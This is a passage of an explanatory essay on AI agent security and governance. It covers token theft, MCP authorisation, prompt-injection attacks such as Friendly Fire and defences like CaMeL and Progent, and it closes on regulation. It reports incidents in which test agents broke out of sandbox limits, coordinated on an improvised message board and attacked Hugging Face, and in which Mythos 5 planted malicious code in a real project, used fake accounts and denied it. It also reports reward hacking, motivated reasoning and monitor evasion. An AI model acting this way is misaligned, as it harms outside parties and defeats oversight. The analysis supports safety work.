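Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations without having to trick the agent, according to Kovalsky in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. Short expiry times limit this kind of theft, and so do tokens that work only with a secret key the agent keeps. In September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

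### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

One agent may use tools from dozens of makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to them. The harness connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers the tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol, compares the service that issues access tokens to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The server checks the token and can still refuse access under its own rules.

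WorkOS (2026), which sells log-in software, explains that tokens are short-lived and tied to one server under the protocol's July 2026 version. Otherwise, a malicious server could reuse an agent's token elsewhere. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the new version also clarifies how an agent can request more access partway through a long task. An agent can therefore start with very little access, though planted text could also prompt it to request more.

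All of this is optional in MCP, and many operators leave it out. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* reports a May 2026 study in which researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in. The researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they examined that used OAuth. Some of the open servers may offer nothing sensitive, and the study predates the July version of MCP. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, makes agent identity a priority for future versions.

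### A token for the delegation itself

An ordinary OAuth token may not reveal that the caller is an AI agent, or what that agent can't do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose using three tokens together:

- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an everyday log-in.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can describe its abilities and limits.
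- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, until when, and how to cancel the grant.

In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and bases its diagnosis on the text alone. If the agent's token had listed that limit, the portal could have requested a human review.

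South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can exactly enforce a resource limit such as "read the machine list", but no simple rule can determine whether a given command falls within a task limit such as "look for weaknesses". They would therefore build on resource limits and use a language model only to translate the user's wishes into rules for the user to check.

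In an example from South and colleagues, a user allows access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". Such a rule could miss a folder of invoices called "March", which would stay open unless the user noticed it. The scheme is plausible, but South and colleagues leave testing how well the model translates instructions into rules to future work.

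Later proposals tie permission to a single transaction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, the user signs a mandate bound to the contents of a purchase. *Provable Authority* also proposes rechecking the agent's authority just before each transaction, reserving the amount against an overall limit, and then issuing a credential that works once. Without the reservation, five sub-agents sharing a $500 limit could each spend $500, or $2,500 in total, if they all checked the limit before any of them had paid.

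### NIST's project

NIST has spent 2026 working out how organisations should combine these standards. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible demonstration project, including on how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The first stage would cover only agents inside organisations and exclude those that arrive from untrusted outside sources.

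More than 600 responses followed. In September, NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration with agents in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

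NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. The project is still taking comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI). NIST plans to finish with a practice guide containing worked examples, but hasn't published it yet.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

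The principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is to give each program only the access its job requires. Six national cyber agencies applied it to agents in May 2026. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes their advice to limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". It also cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, in which 63% of organisations couldn't restrict their agents to a stated purpose.

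One reason for the principle is the "confused deputy" problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A company let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a customer told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, it overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

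An agent is much easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads might act as an instruction. In run (d), every check passes and the log looks normal because the agent is using the administrator's valid account. Ordinary access control checks whether an account may take an action, but not where the instruction to take it came from.

Telling the agent in its system prompt to ignore such text is weak protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to refuse every tool call that no rule allows. They also advise filtering out records the user isn't cleared to see before those records reach the model.

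### Friendly Fire

Security agents are especially exposed to hijacking because their job includes reading material an attacker may have written. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) introduces Friendly Fire, an attack by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. They asked coding agents to check third-party software for security problems, and text planted in the software got the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

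ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes where the agent approves its own commands. Milanov and Khlaaf tested three Claude models and GPT-5.5. The harm occurs even though the user is a defender who has a legitimate task, an agent built for honest work and full rights over the machine.

The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, because models can't reliably separate data from instructions and developers can't fix this inside the model. The demonstration supports the warning about models better than it supports the ban, because it shows that the attack is possible in popular products but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. A ban would also deny defenders the kind of help that Hugging Face got from a model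 after its July break-in.

The institute's more detailed advice is narrower. It warns against agents that take in untrusted data while they can run arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems, or feed their output into decisions that nobody checks. It does not rule out agents designed to keep untrusted data away from those powers.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Many defences against prompt injection train the model to resist it or use a filter to detect it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. An alternative is to assume the model will sometimes obey planted instructions, and to design the system so that little damage results when it does.

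*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes **CaMeL**, a system that separates choosing actions from reading data. Suppose the administrator asks an agent to scan the office machines, look up security notices for any old software, and email a report. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that carries out the steps in order. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the web pages. An instruction planted in a page reaches only the second model and can't add a step, because the program was complete before the agent opened the page.

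A fixed program isn't enough by itself. If one step is "send the report to the address on the contact page", an outsider can change the address without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it, and checks the labels before every tool call. If the address came from an untrusted page, CaMeL would block a confidential report from being sent there or ask the user first.

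CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Its guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what the second model extracts, so a planted sentence could still make the report wrong.

A seven-point loss is small for office work, where an agent can often plan the whole task in advance. The loss would probably be larger for checking a network, where each step depends on what the last one found. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the same separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model wrote a plan with branches before it saw anything untrusted. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also alter what was on the screen to make an agent take the wrong branch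 of a legitimate plan.

**Progent**, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), adds rules to an agent's tools without changing the agent's loop. A rule might allow the scanning tool only for addresses on a list, or the email tool only for one recipient. Software outside the model checks each call and blocks any the rules don't allow. In the first version of the study, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. A revised version reports a success rate of zero with hand-written rules, and little loss of usefulness.

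Progent looks better than CaMeL on those numbers, but somebody has to write good rules for every kind of task. A language model can draft them, though it may make mistakes. The rules also check what a call contains but not where its contents came from, so a planted sentence can still trigger any call the rules allow.

Meta's **Rule of Two** (2025) is a guideline for designers and has no benchmark score. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it has all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Help Net Security describes guidance with nearly the same list.

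How much the restriction limits the agent depends on which property the designer removes. A network-checking agent naturally has all three, so a designer might let it read the machines but not send anything, and have a separate session send the report. The second session would need to receive the report as fixed fields, such as a machine's address and software version, because free text could include the planted sentence. An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, an agent with no private data can delete a public website if a planted sentence tells it to.

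These designs are the best evidence that architecture can determine whether an agent does harm. Two agents could have the same model, tools, accounts and goal, and differ only in whether a web page can influence their next action. Unlike an approval setting, CaMeL's separation is built into the architecture. But it protects whoever runs the agent, including a thief, whose agent would be harder to hijack with Mantis, a research system that plants text on a network to take over intruders' agents.

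### Permissions for the network-checking agent

The narrowest useful permissions for the administrator's agent might look like this:

| Question | Permission |
| --- | --- |
| Who is it? | An account that only this agent uses |
| For whom is it acting? | A token naming the administrator who started the run |
| Which machines may it contact? | The 200 office addresses on the company's list |
| What may it do there? | Look for running services and read their version numbers |
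| What may it read elsewhere? | Security notices on five manufacturers' websites |
| Where may it write? | One report folder, with no email or uploads |
| For how long? | From 8 p.m. to midnight tonight |
| What is recorded? | Every tool call, in a log that the agent's account can't change |

The company lists the network addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others by default. A firewall should enforce the list, so that the limit holds whatever the model outputs. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says he lets his agents communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target".

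These limits make run (a) safer but less useful. The administrator also asked how someone could get in, but while this agent can report an old web server, it can't prove that an attack on it works. It would also miss routes that pass through several machines, like the five-step route that AISI's agent found. The administrator could let it try attacks on a copy of the server, or approve single attempts on the real one.

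The hired tester in (b) can turn the contract into a similar list. The tester's agent would then stay off the payroll supplier's server and stop working when the contract ends. But these limits are on the tester's computer, so the company has to trust the tester to use them.

In (d), the hijacked agent can't open the password file and has no way to send it to a stranger. The outsider could still get the agent to leave a vulnerable machine out of the report, because the agent is allowed to write the report. The limits also depend on the agent being unable to bypass them, and NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten password to gain more access.

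The table restricts only the company's own agent, so it doesn't affect the thief in (c), who runs a private copy with an employee's password. South and colleagues' tokens wouldn't help much either, since someone who can log in as the employee could probably sign a delegation token as the employee. The company would do better to limit what each employee's account can open and to require a second proof of identity at log-in, measures that work equally well against a thief without an agent.

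### What human approval adds

When an agent needs broad permissions, the usual extra protection is to have a person approve risky actions. This works best against accidents. For example, an administrator who sees that the agent is about to scan another company's addresses by mistake will reject the scan.

Human approval works less well when the agent asks for it too often. NIST compares the problem to a trick in which attackers send someone log-in requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times, and the administrator reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread. A single harmful request then has a 90% chance of getting through. If the agent asks only three times, the administrator will probably read all three requests.

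The guidance in Help Net Security therefore recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, however confident the model is, and that low-impact ones run unattended. NIST also mentions having the user approve a plan at the start. This would suit a design like CaMeL, because the user would see the program before any untrusted text could affect it. For approvals during a run, the harness should show the exact command, since a hijacked model could describe a harmful command as harmless.

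The AI Now Institute argues that human oversight isn't enough for security work, because people under time pressure approve requests without really checking them. That is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, though reviewers would still catch some mistakes if they were sent a few well-chosen requests.

Approval does nothing against a malicious operator, who can agree to every step or, like the Thai ministry's intruder, switch the requests off.

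## Agents that exceed what they were asked to do

Permissions protect outsiders only while the agent stays within them. In July 2026, two organisations that meant no harm ran agents that attacked strangers, although no outsider had hijacked the agents. Capability, design purpose and authorisation are therefore not enough to decide whether an agent is harmful.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

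OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a given weakness in software and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent could attack its own target inside a sandbox and install software packages, but it wasn't supposed to reach the internet or exchange messages with agents working on other tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on released models to measure the most the models could do.

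Between 8 and 13 July, agents set up a message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Hugging Face had trouble getting commercial models to help it investigate, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July.

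OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

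*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares conflicting accounts of why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right flags by cheating, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected it to reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

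### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour and traces the most important one, cheating, to training. Developers improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Sometimes an attempt is rewarded for succeeding in a way nobody intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the research model's training runs.

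The agents were also very persistent, as OpenAI had trained the research model to be. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had more room to reason before finishing were more likely to join the board.

The third pattern was unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step in a test where half the agents couldn't finish their tasks. One line of configuration listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, though nobody had assigned them the board.

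Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent had written in its reasoning that its task was to exploit a test target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face), and that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. The message had much the same effect as the planted sentence in run (d), although it was neither Hugging Face's consent nor an instruction from OpenAI.

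Other agents joined the attack without being urged. One wrote that the group was attacking an outside company, that "This is arguably unauthorized", and that it could be risky, but continued because of its goal. A few agents refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't". Since the same model sometimes joined and sometimes declined under similar conditions, its disposition is best described as a tendency whose rate researchers can measure.

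### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

The second case happened at AISI, whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to get through simulated company networks. AISI allowed the agents onto the open internet to download tools and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that models with safety training needed that instruction.

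In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 failed to find a way into the simulated network and searched online for anything connected with it. It settled on a small open-source project unrelated to the test, submitted malicious code, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the attempt lasted 34 hours. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it.

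The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped all the runs within an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News rightly warns against reading these counts as rates, since most of the actions came from a single chain of events. Counting runs is slightly fairer, and by that measure 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without leaving the permitted scope, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

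### Replaying the attack

One incident isn't enough to tell whether Mythos 5 attacked a stranger out of confusion. The agent had called the maintainer a "persona", as though the person were a character in the exercise. If it mistook a real person for a character, the attack was an accident that a more competent model would have avoided.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. To the harness's summary of the agent's work so far, they added facts indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another model simulating everything outside so that no one could be harmed. In separate copies of the run, they asked the model whether continuing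 would hurt anybody.

When asked, after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But without being asked, it went on attacking in all 25 trials even after 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking. Lack of information therefore explains little of the behaviour, since the model could draw the right conclusion from what it had.

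Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of bad argument in the model's reasoning about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. In one common argument, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. The term fits well enough, whether or not anything in the model resembles a human motive.

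In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

### Eight models in the same situations

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each a security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its reasoning text.

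| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
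| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a more skilful model with the same tendencies might have overcome the obstacles. The zero for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret because the newer Claude models raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or better at noticing tests.

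In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better in a real network. But its instructions prohibited those targets even in the exercise, and Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person.

The replays are another reason not to rely on the low rates alone. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack in the new scenarios. But when the researchers gave them the summary of Mythos 5's attack, which was already under way, all three often continued it in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. This matters when agents take over work from each other, because a model that rarely starts an attack may still finish one.

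### Disposition as a fourth determinant

An agent's disposition is what it tends to do with its capability and access, including in situations its instructions don't cover. AISI's scenarios come close to isolating disposition. Every model had the same goal, permissions and simulated surroundings, and an honest operator, but the attack rate ranged from 0% to 60%. Differences in capability could explain part of that range. They don't easily explain the difference between Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, unless the successor was just better at recognising the test.

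An agent's design purpose also doesn't settle whether it is benign or harmful, because its disposition can differ from what its makers intended. OpenAI wanted a model that would keep working on hard problems, and rewarded it for solving them. It didn't want one that would break into another company after failing at an exercise.

Training is probably the main source of an agent's disposition. Nobody told any of these agents to attack an outsider, and models with different training behaved very differently in the same harness. OpenAI's records also show that the relevant behaviour increased during training. However, OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the event and had no matching model trained without the faulty rewards for comparison. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and AISI lacked the information to do so.

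The harness contributes as well. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, using the harness and system prompt that customers get reduced the rate at which a model compromised outside systems by more than 100-fold at best. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and because the harness and prompt changed together, the result doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. But if the figure is even roughly right, a company can make a model much less likely to act on a bad disposition without retraining it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can just as easily leave those protections out.

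### Whether the operators were simply careless

One objection is that both organisations created these conditions themselves. They switched off safeguards and gave very capable models the task of breaking into computers. AISI also gave the models internet access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute itself had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. If the operators were at fault, the problem was authorisation after all, since a careful operator would have granted less access and stated the limits.

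This objection is a strong one. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. OpenAI also had warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. One result from the replays also supports the objection more than Järviniemi and colleagues' emphasis suggests. Sixteen facts about the maintainer had no effect on how often Mythos 5 attacked, but when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attacks fell from 25 in 25 trials to 3 in 25. The remaining three are concerning, as Järviniemi and colleagues say, but AISI could have achieved most of that improvement by adding a sentence.

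The objection fits OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI had set technical limits on internet access and communication, and the agents got past them. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, so it is harder to judge how clearly OpenAI had also stated those limits in words. Still, some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, so they had enough information to recognise the limit.

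The attacks were wrong because neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer had authorised them, but we also need to consider the agent's disposition to explain why an agent with an honest user made them. A user can't list every stranger an agent must leave alone, so the user has to rely on the agent to behave sensibly in situations the instructions don't cover. Someone who hires a locksmith to open a jammed safe similarly relies on them not to break into the neighbours' houses.

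Who is to blame is a separate question from what caused the harm. OpenAI trained the research model and ran the test, so it is responsible for both the model's disposition and the test's loose limits. AISI operated Mythos 5 but didn't train it, so blaming AISI alone would overlook Anthropic's responsibility. Anthropic itself says the failures aren't necessarily specific to cyber incidents and reflect wider issues with the model's conduct in tests, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

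Some misconfigured tests are closer to operator error. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude models had entered real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live by mistake. A model that believes what it is told can do damage without a tendency to overreach, though judging how much contrary evidence it ignored would require the details of each run.

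Better limits and monitoring would reduce the harm whatever its cause. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a second model reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. Motivated reasoning makes monitoring harder, because the text a monitor reads may present an attack as a harmless exercise. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents for that reason. Writing about a different OpenAI model in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi accepts monitoring as an extra layer but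 not as a lasting answer to a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions.

### The case against building autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the trouble starts earlier, with the decision to build systems that pursue goals on their own. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They grade systems by how much control people hand over to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools and decides whether to take another step, and at the highest level it writes and runs new code. They conclude that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should stop short of the highest level and keep some human control.

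They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed thousands of Soviet missiles approaching. People checked other warning systems and found nothing. With a fully autonomous system, nobody would have made that check. A human also intervened in the Mythos 5 case, but the maintainer who stopped the attack was its intended victim, not the agent's supervisor.

Both July incidents involved agents at the top of this scale, running code without anyone approving it. That fits the argument, but agents like these also do a great deal of harmless work. Ordinary coding agents write and run their own code, and the models in AISI's scenarios had the same autonomy whether they attacked in 60% of runs or none. Autonomy seems to add risk mainly by removing a human check. How much harm follows depends on how often that check would have been needed, which depends on the agent's disposition.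 Mitchell and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody can yet measure disposition well enough to rely on it, as the doubts about the newest Claude models show.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent trained to earn rewards may learn to deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Their more radical proposal is to build a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on ordinary agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was above a set limit.

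AISI's replays offer some support for the guardrail idea. Mythos 5 often answered correctly when asked separately about harm, even though it did not act on that answer during its task. The support is limited because, without the added facts, it often answered wrongly, and its errors favoured the attack. Bengio and colleagues would hope to avoid that bias by training the system to be accurate and never rewarding it for finishing a task.

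### How a harness turns a predictor into an agent

The most awkward objection to the Scientist AI is that a harness can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, even though nobody trained the model to be one. A programmer can write a loop that asks the system which command would most probably get into a certain network, runs the command, adds the output to the next question and asks again. Happe and Cito's Cochise shows how little code such a harness needs.

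Defenders of the proposal can reply that the resulting agent would still be safer than today's agents. Training would not have taught it to cheat or to persist regardless of the harm, so an honest user would face less risk of overreach. That is plausible, but it depends on which questions the programmer has the loop send to the model. If they cover only what would succeed, the most accurate answer may be to attack a stranger's software project. The programmer also has to include questions about harm, which a thief won't do. A Scientist AI with open weights would therefore do little to prevent misuse unless its owners also controlled who could build on it.

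Making agents less persistent would also make them less useful. Customers want agents that finish long jobs without supervision, and OpenAI describes persistence as crucial for complex tasks. The company still trains for persistence, but it now also rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. This directly addresses one cause of the July attack, and a model that stops when it should is still pursuing a goal. It isn't clear yet how well the training works. A developer that decides not to offer agents at all should expect competitors to sell them.

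Architecture would also matter more if the underlying model were non-agentic. In today's agents, much of the tendency to overreach seems to come from training, so it remains whatever harness the model is used in. With a Scientist AI, the harness would make the system pursue goals, so the harness's design would largely determine whether the system considered anyone else's interests before acting.

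## Governance: which part of the system to regulate

Governments can regulate an agent at four points: its harness, its model, the organisation that deploys it, and what people do with it. Harm can come from misuse, accidents, hijacking or agents that exceed their task, and a rule at one point may help against some of these but not others. The rule will also burden legitimate users, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers may be able to ignore it.

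### Licences and defaults for harnesses

The bluntest rule would require a licence to publish or run a harness such as Hermes. Few people propose this, because harnesses are easy to write and widely useful. A programmer could rewrite Cochise's 630 lines in days, and a model could do it much faster. Whoever hacked the Thai ministry was already breaking the law and probably would not have applied for a licence.

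A US export rule from January 2025 also covered the weights of the most advanced models but not necessarily their harnesses, the code around them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

A rule about default settings would be more useful. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies to sell software with secure defaults. For an agent, that could mean keeping approval requests and a sandbox on until the user turns them off. Many people never change a default, so this would reduce accidents and hijacking with little added burden, whichever model they use. It would not reduce deliberate misuse, since a malicious user can change the settings. The act also exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially, so it would not cover some free agents.

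Makers could also tell users which models they tested. Happe and colleagues recommend that makers name the exact model versions and test at least two, to show how much of an agent's performance comes from the harness. A company that later connected a different model would then know that the maker hadn't tested that combination.

### Duties for model developers

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it meant to regulate uses of AI, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which thousands of products can share. Negotiators filled it by adding duties for the models' developers, as Uuk (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

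The Act therefore classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its intended use, and a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" based on its capabilities and reach. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into civilian or military machines.

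The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Evidence of that purpose includes the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a provider can influence how the Act classifies its product by what it writes about it. To limit this, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan also for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

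This kind of misuse need not involve bad intent. An administrator who approves sixty requests without reading them is behaving predictably, and an outsider who plants instructions in a web page is now predictable too. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention security testing. The duty therefore usually won't cover a penetration-testing agent, or a general assistant that somebody turns into one. The Act regulates such agents mainly through their models.

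Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), the risks they must address include cyber offences and AI acting outside human control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

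US states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are designed to prevent catastrophes, so a model that helped thieves rob hundreds of small businesses might fall far below their thresholds.

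Such duties can reduce misuse because they give developers a reason to keep safeguards working. They are also the most direct way to influence an agent's disposition, which seems to come mainly from training. They do less to reduce accidents and hijacking, which depend heavily on how the customer sets up the agent.

Their main weakness is that they rely on evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. GPT-5.2's compliance with harmful chemistry requests also ranged from 2% to 72% depending on the harness, so a developer that tests the model alone could truthfully report the 2% figure.

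These duties are weaker for open-weight models, but they still apply. The EU's lighter rules for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, and the law firm Freshfields notes that publishing a model in a public repository counts as placing it on the market. So a developer may have to run the same evaluations whether it sells access or gives the weights away. But once people download the weights, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or restore safeguards they remove.

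Some European officials would go further than evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said a company that considers its own system very dangerous should keep it off the market, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*. Taken literally, that would rule out trusted-access programmes, including the one that made the Firefox repairs possible.

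### Whether the AI Act covers internal tests

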